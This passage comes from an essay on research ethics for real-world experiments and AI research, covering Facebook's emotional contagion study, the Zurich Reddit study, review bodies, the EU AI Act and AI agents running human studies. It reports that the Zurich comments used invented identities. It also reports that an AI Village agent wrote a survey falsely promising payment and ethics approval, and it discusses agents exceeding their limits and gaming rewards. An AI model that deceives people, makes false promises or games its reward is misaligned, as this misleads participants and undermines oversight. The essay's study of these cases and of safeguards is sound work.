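An obvious objection is that such packages are common. A driver, for example, can't use a toll road without paying. Mollen replies that the driver knows about the toll, and that a road built as a toll road was never free to use. He concedes that turning a free road into a toll road would raise the same moral questions as his other cases. He thinks coupling is worse when people need the place or service more, when the test is more dangerous, and when they have less control over it. Testing something in a person's home therefore needs a better justification than testing it in one shop among many.

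This is a useful way to compare cases, but it does not distinguish research from other changes. If Eindhoven had installed the lights permanently without studying them, people who disliked them would still have had to avoid the street. Coupling explains why changing a public place can wrong people, but not why measuring the results would make the wrong greater. The exception is when the measuring is itself intrusive, as it was when Dutch police analysed sound and video from the same street for signs of aggression.

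Mollen's second problem is that researchers often cannot tell who their subjects are. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had not identified her as someone it might hit, and the person meant to monitor it was distracted by a phone. Neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the test. Even if they had, Uber could not have asked Herzberg for consent, because it couldn't have known who would cross that road.

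Other writers had noticed this difficulty with consent, but Mollen shows that it affects most of the other protections too. Researchers who do not know who their subjects are cannot weigh each person's risk against that person's benefit, exclude vulnerable people, explain the study afterwards or find the people they have harmed. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara until the 1960s and offered compensation in 2010. By then many victims had died, and others were hard to trace. Nomads had also collected contaminated scrap metal from the sites and made it into jewellery and kitchen utensils, exposing people who had never been near a test.

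Withdrawing from an experiment is hardest when the subject lives in the laboratory. Delft has three experimental houses on its campus that imitate Dutch terraced houses of the 1970s. People live in them for up to two years while researchers test insulation, heating and smart-home devices. A resident who wants to withdraw has to move out, whereas someone testing a device in her own home can have it removed. Mollen cites an estimate that moving house in Britain cost about £7,000 on average in 2020, and he regards such costs as a penalty for withdrawing, which research codes forbid.

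The residents chose these houses, though, and pay less than the market rent. They would also have to move when their contracts ended, so withdrawing only makes them move sooner. But a resident who cannot afford to move this month may put up with an experiment she wants to leave. Mollen suggests that researchers either pay for withdrawing residents to move to similar housing, or admit only temporary visitors who have homes to return to. Delft already has a relocation policy for its student studios.

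### The Facebook emotional contagion study

Facebook had none of these excuses in its most notorious experiment, because it knew who its subjects were and could have messaged each of them. For one week in January 2012, it altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds, the stream of friends' posts on the site's main page. Adam Kramer, a Facebook researcher, and two researchers from Cornell University worked on the study to find out whether emotions spread between people who never meet face to face.

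Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For one group of users, Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts. Each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For a second group, Facebook hid negative posts in the same way. Each group had a control group for whom Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

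| | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts in the feed | down 0.10 percentage points | up 0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts in the feed | up 0.06 | down 0.07 |

The largest of these changes is one word in every thousand, or about 0.02 standard deviations. If users' shares of positive words followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user who had seen fewer positive posts would have a lower share than a randomly chosen control user about 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers argued in the paper that even tiny effects add up across a network of Facebook's size. But people may copy their friends' words without sharing their feelings, so the study is weak evidence that the experiment made anyone sadder. The small average could also include a larger effect on a few users who were already depressed, and the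 published paper reports no check on them.

No ethics committee reviewed the experiment before it began. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. Cornell's committee decided it did not need to review the work, because Facebook had collected the data on its own and the university's researchers would only be using existing results. The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. This did not meet the Belmont Report's standard for consent, because the users did not know there was an experiment. According to press reports, the policy did not mention research until four months after the study.

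The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in June 2014, and a public outcry followed. In July the journal printed an "editorial expression of concern" but did not retract the paper. Its editor explained that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, but that the rule did not bind Facebook or forbid the academics to use the company's data. The editor still called it a "matter of concern" that Facebook might not have respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. That October, Facebook announced stricter internal review of its research, but a company's own staff are not independent of the people who want the results.

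An ethics committee might well have approved the study, because the risk was probably small and telling users beforehand which posts were missing would have spoiled the result. But a committee could have required Facebook to tell them afterwards. Mollen quotes two political scientists, Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi, who reject the excuse that such studies are too big for consent: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions."

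### Should research ethics apply only to science?

If Cornell had run the same experiment with federal money, it would have needed ethics review. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, argues that nothing justifies this difference. He considers four possible justifications, which he develops further in his thesis:

- *Science is more dangerous.* Some of it is, but Uber's test killed someone, while many academic studies are harmless.
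- *Science happens in a different setting.* Academics also run experiments in streets and on websites.
- *Science has different goals.* Both universities and companies do research to make money, to solve social problems and out of curiosity.
- *Scientists have special professional duties.* Doctors did not readily accept the first research codes either, so a profession's present view of its duties cannot settle what they should be. Mollen admits that this reply is inconclusive.

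Mollen adds that unequal rules encourage evasion. An academic who expects a committee to refuse a study can let a company collect the data and then analyse them as existing records. He does not accuse the Cornell researchers of doing this on purpose, but their case shows how easy it would be to do so.

Mollen's argument shows that who pays for a study is a poor guide to whether it needs review, but not that companies should face the rules academics face now. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Mollen quotes, points out that if companies need not worry about consent or oversight, perhaps academics should be exempt too. Mollen prefers to raise the standard for companies but leaves others to make the full case. He also acknowledges that there is little evidence that ethics rules prevent abuse.

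The cost of reviewing low-risk studies is a reason to review selectively. A large website may test thousands of changes a year, many of them as trivial as the colour of a button. It would make more sense to exempt trivial tests and require outside review of dangerous or deceptive ones, whoever runs them. OkCupid, a dating site, told some badly matched users that they were good matches, to see whether they would talk to each other more. Users relied on the site's match scores to choose whom to meet, so an outsider should have had the chance to object.

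### The case against calling it an experiment

Critics of van de Poel's approach say it applies the word "experiment" so broadly that the word no longer distinguishes anything. In an ordinary experiment, somebody changes something on purpose and observes the result. A company that sells a new gadget and never looks at what happens has done only the first. If every release is an experiment, so is every new law, restaurant and marriage, and people cannot treat them all like drug trials.

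Van de Poel partly answers the objection that a release isn't an experiment if nobody is observing the results. He distinguishes the experiment that happens anyway from a deliberate, responsible one, and argues that the first should become the second. The lack of observation is then a reason to criticize the company rather than the word "experiment". He also limits the term to technologies with little operating experience, although he admits that the line is hard to draw. His conditions would work just as well without the label, since a town can ask who will monitor driverless cars and who can stop them without deciding whether they are an experiment.

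A more practical worry is that calling a release an experiment will discourage testing. Suppose a social network with 100 million users has a new way of ranking posts that would seriously harm one user in 10,000. If it tries the change on 1% of users first, notices the problem and stops, it harms about 100 people. If it releases the change to everyone at once, it harms about 10,000. A rule that required review for the trial but not for the full release would make the more dangerous choice the easier one. It would also work against van de Poel's own condition that technology should scale up gradually.

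Public opinion may push companies the same way. In 2019, Michelle Meyer and colleagues published 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps like those on the Michigan checklist. Some participants read that he had the steps printed on the back of every doctor's badge, and others that he put them on posters in every treatment room. A third group read that he randomly assigned patients to one arrangement or the other to see which saved more lives. People objected more to the randomized comparison than to either policy imposed on everybody. The researchers found the same pattern in several other areas, and it was as strong among relevant professionals as among other people.

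Robert Mislavsky and two colleagues replied that averages can produce this pattern even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose half the participants rate badges 5 out of 5 and posters 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3, but the experiment averages 1 if everyone rates it the same as the policy they like less. To test this explanation, Meyer's group asked 1,955 people in 2020 to rate both policies and the experiment. Many disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of both policies, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation.

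Some of these objections may be reasonable. A participant may suspect that a director who runs a trial already has a favourite, or think that patients should know when chance decides their treatment. But the hospital's patients would be no safer if the director simply guessed. The finding is only a limited defence of Facebook. Its software was already choosing which posts people saw, and Kramer said afterwards that the company wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out. But users who accepted this selection might still have objected if Facebook had announced that it would permanently hide their friends' good news.

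Regulators could avoid discouraging tests by applying their rules to the change a company makes, rather than to measuring its effects. A company would then need permission for a dangerous change whether it reached 1% of users or all of them, but wouldn't need permission to test which of two harmless designs worked better.

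## How is research on AI reviewed today?

Whether researchers need outside permission to study an AI system still depends mostly on who runs the study and whether it has human subjects, and much less on how dangerous the system is. Much AI research therefore never goes to an ethics committee, even though its results can reach the public quickly. According to the World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), a company can bring a product to market within 12 months of the research behind it.

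### Research that committees never see

Suppose a university team trains a program to find breast cancer on mammograms. It downloads 100,000 old images without the patients' names, trains the program on most of them, and compares its answers on the rest with doctors' diagnoses. The team never meets a patient and cannot identify one, so under the Common Rule its work is not human-subjects research. Swiss law does not require a committee's approval for research on anonymised data either. By contrast, India's medical research council requires review even when researchers reuse existing health records.

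The exemption assumes that nobody can identify the people in the data. With a university committee's approval, a researcher in New Zealand removed the names from a set of chest X-rays and shared the images with researchers worldwide. A later project showed that software could link X-rays of the same person, so anyone with a named X-ray of a patient could find that patient's other X-rays. The hosting platforms were asked to take the images down. WHO adds that some data, including voice recordings and genomes, cannot be fully anonymised.

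Even if the mammograms are perfectly anonymous, a program trained mostly on those of white women may miss cancers in other women. Those women were not subjects of the study, and an ethics committee may not count long-range effects on them.

Some AI research is not reviewed by ethics committees because its topic is software. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report that committees such as Stanford's do not regard a study as human subjects research if it is about an algorithm rather than human behaviour. This can leave out the online workers whom AI researchers often pay to label data, which can include disturbing material. It is unclear whether these workers count as human subjects, although a psychologist who showed volunteers the same material to measure their distress would need approval.

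Companies can also avoid review by calling a study product improvement, refusing to reveal trade secrets to outsiders, or using their own committee. Projects may go unreviewed even when a company works with a public body. Google's AI company, DeepMind, received identifiable patient records from Britain's National Health Service without the patients' explicit consent, and no ethics committee reviewed the project.

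Much of this research is harmless, and committees whose members are mostly unpaid could not read all of it. Even WHO thinks some uses of AI, such as more sophisticated statistical analysis of existing data, may not need ethics review.

### Proposals for better review

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions and on eight interviews. It found that research ethics committees lacked time and training, and that company committees were secretive. Committees also reviewed a project only once, before it began, although problems such as bias may appear only later.

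Some of the most criticized AI studies had passed ethics review, including those of image-recognition programs that supposedly identified gay people or criminals. The danger lay in what governments might do with the finished programs, so more review of the same kind would not have stopped the studies. The institute wanted committees to review high-risk projects at several stages and to ask for statements of each project's effects on society. It also wanted national research bodies to write new principles, a "Belmont 2.0".

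An Oxford group doubted that new principles were necessary. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop in March 2024 for the university's researchers and ethics committee members. Participants generally agreed that the established principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI research. Some worried that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk. For example, a project that uses AI to turn its findings into art probably doesn't need the full review that a new diagnostic tool may deserve.

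The workshop participants' main criticism was that review is too rigid. A team may find a better AI method between approval and the start of the study, so the participants proposed trying "rolling review" for projects likely to change. Oxford is setting up a panel of specialist advisers and a register of AI studies, and is monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. The workshop collected opinions at one university, so it cannot show that these measures work. The participants also found no practical way for a committee to judge a project's energy use or effects on society, and suggested that funders might be better able to.

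WHO divides AI-related health research into three kinds, which differ in how likely a committee is to see them.

| Kind of research | Example | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|
| Research on data, using AI | Training a program on old mammograms | Often none if the data are public or anonymised |
| Research using AI as a tool | Having a language model suggest hypotheses or select participants | Usually only if the study itself has human subjects |
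| Research on AI tools | Testing a diagnostic program on patients | Required if people take part, but companies may call it product improvement |

The second kind includes research on synthetic data, which an AI model generates to resemble real patients' records. Synthetic data can protect privacy, but some real patients may still be identifiable, and a researcher could use synthetic data to avoid review.

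In what it calls "considerations", WHO recommends that funders, journals, regulators and the committees that control access to databases each check part of a project, alongside ethics committees. Ethics committees would get more money, training and AI expertise, and could require researchers to submit a risk assessment, an assessment of wider effects and the results of any tests for bias. Governments would check that companies' own committees judge independently. Countries with little AI research could set up one specialist committee, or share one with their neighbours.

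Having funders and databases set conditions for research would close more gaps than training ethics committee members, because those conditions can cover studies that have no human subjects. But WHO leaves open which studies ethics committees should review. It suggests sorting them by risk, though somebody would still have to check a researcher's claim that her study is low-risk.

AI could do some of an ethics committee's reading. In a study that WHO cites, four general-purpose language models gave appropriate information about informed consent but did worse at identifying risks to participants and judging whether a placebo was suitable. The panels that Lidz observed were also better at correcting consent forms than at weighing risks, so such a model might help a committee most with consent forms, where it needs the least help.

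### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone who changes their mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI language models to write comments there. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to the news site 404 Media. The researchers said one of them had checked every comment before it was posted.

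The researchers compared three methods. In the first, a model was given only the post it was answering. The second used a model trained on comments that had already won deltas. In the third, another model guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. The researchers' instructions to the AI falsely claimed that the users had given informed consent.

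The accounts also used invented identities to support their arguments. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its members did not know that they were in an experiment, that they were arguing with software, or that software had profiled some of them. The researchers told the moderators only in March 2025, and the moderators told the members in late April.

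A year earlier, in April 2024, a faculty ethics committee at the university had called the planned study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. But the university later explained that the committee's opinions were only recommendations. The moderators reported that the researchers had told the committee they would use arguments based on people's values, and had then switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

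The moderators complained, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It did not try to block publication at first, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The faculty committee promised stricter review and said it would consult online communities before such experiments.

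The ethics committee had noticed the main problems in advance, so the failure was in enforcement. The committee could not refuse permission, and nobody compared what the researchers did with what they had proposed. Under the Common Rule, a committee can reject a study, and researchers normally need its approval before they change one. Those rules might have prevented the problems, although an American committee could also have waived the consent requirement if it had judged the risk minimal.

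The researchers argued that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. Telling people which comments came from AI would have ruined it, but the researchers could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance that some replies over the next few months might come from AI. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on posts copied from the forum without posting anything there. Both methods are less realistic than the secret experiment, but neither deceives people who came to the forum for an honest argument.

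The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones. No journal had reviewed the draft. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the AI lied about who it was, which may account for part of its success. A reader may give more weight to a trauma counsellor's opinion than to a stranger's.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A committee that can only advise has little influence unless someone else has a reason to insist on its advice. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has influence because researchers who apply to one of the university's large AI funding programmes cannot receive a grant until they complete the review, even if their project has no human subjects.

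Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, describe how it works:

1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant application. It names the project's main risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and explains how the design will reduce them.
2. The funding programme judges the applications on merit and forwards the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They comment on it and rate their concern from 1 to 5.
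4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals. It clears some and asks the other researchers to respond.
5. When the panel is satisfied, it recommends releasing the money. It can recommend refusal, but the funding programme makes the final decision.

Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organizers began to require specific measures against each risk named.

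In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the seed grants (29%) to respond to its comments, and three of those ten seed proposals needed more than one round of responses. It eventually supported all 41.

One large project planned to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, which an ordinary ethics committee would probably not have asked. It also noticed that a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those least likely to drop out and neglect those who needed help most. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, test them with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity.

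The panel accepted much less from a project on detecting stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. In the end they promised to explain its privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper they published, but an employer who wanted to spy on staff could ignore the papers.

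Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Even if it influenced none of the projects that did not reply, the figure for all 35 would still be about 38%. But the survey relied on the researchers' own impressions, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody has shown that the changes prevented any harm. The method also cannot compel researchers with other funding, or companies that fund their own work, to go through review.

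### Ethics flags at AI conferences

AI conferences can also review company research, because many company researchers want to publish there. Major conferences have introduced statements of a paper's wider impact, checklists, and "ethics flags" that let a reviewer request a separate ethics review. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted several papers only on condition that their authors address ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

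By the time a reviewer raises a flag, however, the authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. If the conference rejects the paper, they can submit it elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined what authors changed before resubmitting. The team found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference. Of these, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The team traced 446 to a later public version and compared the two versions of each paper to see how the authors had dealt with the concern.

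| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| Change to both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Change mainly to procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Change mainly to methods, such as data or evaluation | 5 | 1% |

Only 17% of the papers showed a change to the research itself. In a closer reading of 25 cases, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. One of the three authors who agreed to be interviewed compared peer review to a coin flip. That author had rewritten the introduction and abstract but hardly changed the methods.

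The 17% may understate the effect of flags. The sample leaves out accepted papers, whose authors had the strongest reason to satisfy the reviewers, and it would miss any project that its authors abandoned because of a flag. Some flags may also have been mistaken, since in six of the 25 cases the authors were already following the relevant practice. On the other hand, authors may have made some of the 76 substantive changes for unrelated reasons. The study doesn't report how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection, so it cannot show that they take ethical criticism less seriously.

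Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the problem remains. Usually only one of a flagged paper's three to five reviewers had raised the problem. If each reviewer has a one in four chance of raising it, a new group of four will all miss it 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out papers whose problems nobody noticed. Disclosure would help, but it would come too late for people whose data the researchers had already collected, so Nishi and colleagues also suggest an ethics submission before the full paper.

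### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires a check before some tests begin, including tests run by companies. The check covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Article 60 governs real-world tests of these systems before they go on sale, if the tests take place outside the supervised programmes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. The original text of the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, sets these conditions.

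A company that wants to try its hiring software on real applicants at a large employer must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Both the plan and the test need the authority's approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat this as approval, unless national law rules that out. An ethics committee's silence never counts as approval, so the authority's review could be the weaker check when reviewers are busy.

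The company must also register the test, have qualified people oversee it and protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The test may last up to six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. The company must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. The authority can make unannounced inspections.

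Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires each applicant's informed consent before the test. The company must explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected length, the right to refuse or leave, and how to ask for the software's decision to be reversed or disregarded. Applicants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage, and can demand that the company delete their personal data. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

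These rules are much stricter than any Facebook faced in 2012. But, as Kerasidou and colleagues note, the Act does not directly cover scientific research, so it would not have filled the gap in Zurich even if Switzerland belonged to the EU. It also requires consent only from people who take part in the test, which leaves out bystanders like Elaine Herzberg.

The requirement that a system's outputs be reversible goes further than most research codes, which usually provide for treatment or compensation after a harm rather than a way to undo it. The requirement works well for an exam mark, which a teacher can correct. In the hiring test, a wrongly rejected applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, but this will not help much if the employer has already given the job to someone else.

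## Who is answerable when an AI system runs the experiment?

After the Reddit experiment, the University of Zurich could give the lead researcher a formal warning. AI models had written the comments, but people had designed the study and chosen to deceive the forum's members. An AI scientist can also do much of the designing, since it handles several stages of research itself, from hypothesis to experiment to paper. At least two groups have already let AI systems plan studies of people.

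### A psychology study run by AI agents

In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the first experiment with human participants that an AI system took from idea to manuscript. The system had more than 50 AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. They ran on ordinary commercial language models, and a master agent coordinated them. The table shows what the agents did and what they left to people.

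| Stage | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Searched the literature, proposed hypotheses and ranked them | Supplied two tasks and a questionnaire for the study to use |
| Planning | Designed the study, calculated how many participants it needed and wrote a preregistration | An ethics committee gave its approval |
| Recruiting | Set up a draft study on Prolific, a website that finds paid volunteers | Checked the settings, launched the study and monitored participants' messages |
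| Analysing | Cleaned the data, wrote and ran the code, and interpreted the results | Reran the code afterwards as a check |
| Writing | Made figures, then wrote, reviewed and formatted the paper | Chose between versions of some figures |

The system could have launched the study with a single command, but the researchers kept that step for themselves.

The agents wrote three papers, but only the first involved collecting new data. Of the 288 people recruited, 277 provided usable results. The study found no link between how precisely people remember images and how well they rotate objects in their minds. The other two studies used the same data to address new questions and also found little. Each study took about 17 hours, not counting data collection, and cost about $114 in computing. Paying the participants cost about $4,500.

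Experts who read the papers praised their writing, statistics and use of earlier research. They also found misrepresented theories and claims that the data did not support. One paper gave different numbers of participants in different sections. The system calculated that the third study needed 566 people, but the study had only 277. If 566 people would have given the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect, 277 gave only about 50%.

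Wehr and colleagues consider the work comparable in rigour to that of experienced researchers. But Explore Science, the company that owns the system, funded the project and employs some of the team. Mainstream journals could not give an independent opinion, because publishers require a human author or a substantial human contribution.

The study was safe largely because of decisions people had made. Psychologists had already validated the tasks, and the agents could use only tools the ethics approval covered. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can do research within narrow limits, but it does not show that they would choose safe limits themselves.

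### The AI Village experiment

The organisers of AI Village, a project that watches AI agents work together, set far fewer limits. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, their own computers, internet access and a group chat. They told the models to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects.

The agents decided to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. Claude Opus 4.1 wanted 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented rooms and time slots for an experiment that had no building, staff or budget. The organisers sent messages suggesting a simpler design because they worried that the agents would promise participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents had. GPT-5 did write a survey that falsely promised payment and mentioned an ethics review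 board, but never showed it to anyone.

Thirty-nine people answered a survey, but the agents had mistakenly left out the experimental condition, so there was nothing to compare and the answers could not settle the question.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well remember the experimental condition. The false promises are more worrying, because a more competent agent might have used them to recruit hundreds of people. Tekofsky and the other organisers prevented this because they happened to be watching and were willing to intervene, so in effect they acted as both investigator and ethics committee.

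### What ethics review expects of an investigator

Once an ethics committee has approved a plan, it relies on an investigator who is competent, answers for the protocol and can be punished for breaking the rules. In American drug trials, for example, investigators sign a commitment to conduct or supervise the trial personally, and the FDA can disqualify those who repeatedly or deliberately break its rules.

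An AI scientist might meet the first of these expectations. Its developers can test whether it knows statistics or can spot a dangerous dose. But a degree is a useful sign of competence because certain abilities usually go together in people. Someone who can design a trial with 90 conditions generally knows whether she has a room to run it in. The AI Village agents designed such a trial without knowing whether they had a room, so a committee would have to test an AI scientist on each part of the job.

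An AI system can explain its protocol to an ethics committee and respond to objections, but answering for it afterwards is harder. A participant may complain a year later, when the company has withdrawn the model. The investigator also has to keep promises, such as paying participants or deleting their data, and an AI agent can do this only if somebody gives it the money and access it needs.

The system cannot meet the expectation of liability, because it has no salary, licence or reputation to lose. A university can switch it off, but that only prevents further harm. Defenders of AI scientists could fairly reply that the system also lacks the career ambition that corrupted many human researchers, but the company that sells it has a similar motive. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also warns that autonomous agents are good at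 finding ways to earn a reward without achieving the goal behind it. An agent rewarded for completed studies might, for example, make it hard for participants to leave.

A supervising person can accept liability, keep the promises and remain available for complaints. Whether she can answer for the protocol depends on how well she understands what the system did. In the psychology project, the agents wrote an average of about 7,700 lines of analysis code per study. At five seconds a line, she would need almost 11 hours to read it, while the agents took about eight and a half hours for the whole analysis. If she signs without understanding the work, the institution can punish her, but the participants are no safer. Wehr and colleagues want publishers to distinguish real human accountability from "superficial human attestation", and ethics committees need to make the same distinction.

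### Misconduct and state of mind

In the United States, whether a supervisor has committed research misconduct depends on what she knew. On 14 August 2026, the Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service, released guidance on generative AI. According to Mondaq, the guidance applies the existing rules to AI rather than creating a new offence. Misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. It must depart significantly from accepted practice, and the researcher must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The institution must show that all of this is more likely than not.

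The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on State of Mind* (May 2026) explains that recklessness means indifference to a known risk, not merely a failure to be careful enough. Suppose an AI scientist fills gaps in a trial's data with invented blood-pressure readings, and its supervisor publishes the results. The supervisor would probably count as reckless only if they knew the system might invent data and were indifferent to that risk.

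| What the supervisor did | Probable finding |
|---|---|
| Told the system to invent the readings | Intentional misconduct |
| Noticed the invention and published anyway | Knowing misconduct |
| Knew that the system sometimes invents data, but did not care or check | Reckless misconduct |
| Did not know of any such risk | Honest error, so no misconduct |

In the last case, patients could suffer from a false result even though nobody had committed misconduct. Blaming nobody is sometimes fair, as when a doctor relies on a blood-pressure monitor with an undetected fault. But an AI system running an experiment, unlike a monitor, can decide which patients to recruit or which readings to leave out. The rule also gives supervisors a reason not to learn about their system's faults, because the less they know, the harder it is to prove recklessness.

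Some things reduce this incentive. NIH (2026) tells researchers to review and confirm information when they use AI, so it is becoming harder for them to claim they didn't know about the problem. A university can also punish carelessness under its own rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, expects the definition of recklessness to make both researchers and their supervisors more accountable.

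In *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI*, Spector-Bagdady argues that intent is hard to establish afterwards when a researcher has used AI, and that research communities should instead set standards in advance. For example, a field could require researchers to compare a random sample of their data with the original records before publication. The institution could then check whether the researcher had done this, without having to establish her intent. She might still not be guilty of misconduct, but the comparison would probably have exposed the invented readings.

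Evidence is also a problem because, as Mondaq points out, it may be in temporary chat histories or on an AI company's computers, and the August guidance does not specify which AI-generated materials institutions should keep.

Even with perfect records, the misconduct rules could not replace ethics review. An agent that promises participants confidentiality it cannot provide may wrong them without fabricating, falsifying or plagiarising anything.

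### Who authorises the next experiment?

To prevent such harm, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, 2026) call for three safeguards where agents can start physical experiments: explicit limits on what the agents may do, records of their actions, and points at which a person must approve the next step. They consider loosely worded instructions inadequate because agents have already acted outside their intended limits.

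In its strictest form, this would mean that a named person authorises every physical or irreversible experiment and that a log records the decision. She could stop an agent from mixing chemicals known to explode or giving a volunteer ten times the approved dose. She would not catch a danger that nobody knows about, but the log would at least show who had approved the experiment and what information they had.

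For the psychology study, this took very little work, because one decision covered all 288 participants. A robotic laboratory that uses each result to choose its next experiment might send hundreds of requests a day. A chemist who has to decide on 300 requests in eight hours has 96 seconds for each. She can check that a request resembles the previous ones, but she can hardly think about what might go wrong. Calling this review would be misleading, and her signature may do harm by persuading others that somebody has looked carefully.

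Oversight could depend on how severe the harm might be, whether anyone could reverse it and how much the system decides alone. A robot that grows yeast on different sugars could run overnight unsupervised, while a chemist would have to approve any new compound that might explode. An ethics committee would still review any experiment on people. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind would allow autonomous laboratories where the risk is acceptable. They suggest testing ideas first on a computer, then in small studies and only then at full scale.

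If the requests are sorted so that only 20 of the 300 need the chemist's approval, she has 24 minutes for each. Suppose she detects 40% of dangerous requests in 96 seconds and 80% in 24 minutes. She then catches more of them with sorting than without it, as long as more than half of the dangerous requests reach her. The main drawback is that nobody looks at a dangerous request classed as safe. The AI scientist should therefore not do the sorting alone, and somebody should check a random sample of the requests classed as safe.

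Sorting also misses harms that build up across experiments. One survey might ask for a participant's postcode, another for her date of birth and a third about her illnesses. Each survey might be harmless on its own, but the combined answers could identify her. A committee would need to limit what the system does in total as well as in each study.

A reviewer built into the system could look at every request without getting tired. Wehr and colleagues tested their own review agents, which judge scientific quality rather than ethics, by removing them from one of four stages at a time and running each version three times. Six of the 12 runs failed completely or partly. The final review of a manuscript cost about $2, so adding an ethics reviewer would probably be cheap.

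However, the same team found that when the system started with a mistaken idea, the mistake usually remained after later checks. A built-in ethics reviewer given the Zurich researchers' false claim about informed consent would probably have accepted it. Such a reviewer can catch slips, but somebody outside the system has to check what its owners tell it.

Institutions could test both human and AI reviewers by planting dangerous requests among the real ones, as medical journals planted errors in manuscripts. If the chemist approves most of the dangerous requests, she is no longer reviewing, and the laboratory should send her fewer requests or slow down.

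### The case for more freedom

All these checks slow down a system whose main attraction is speed. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) argues that AI scientists could make research faster, cheaper, more systematic and more reproducible. His team built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. King thinks problems such as climate change and antibiotic resistance require much more productive science. If he is right, needless delay also causes deaths, as critics of ethics review say slow committees do. But he warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions.

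Another advantage of AI systems is that they can save every analysis they try, whereas a human researcher rarely writes down the ones she abandons. This would help with the selective reporting that Vaccaro wants preregistration to prevent, provided that the owner publishes the whole record and not just the run that worked. The record is less reliable for learning why a system made a choice, because the reason a model gives may not be the actual cause.

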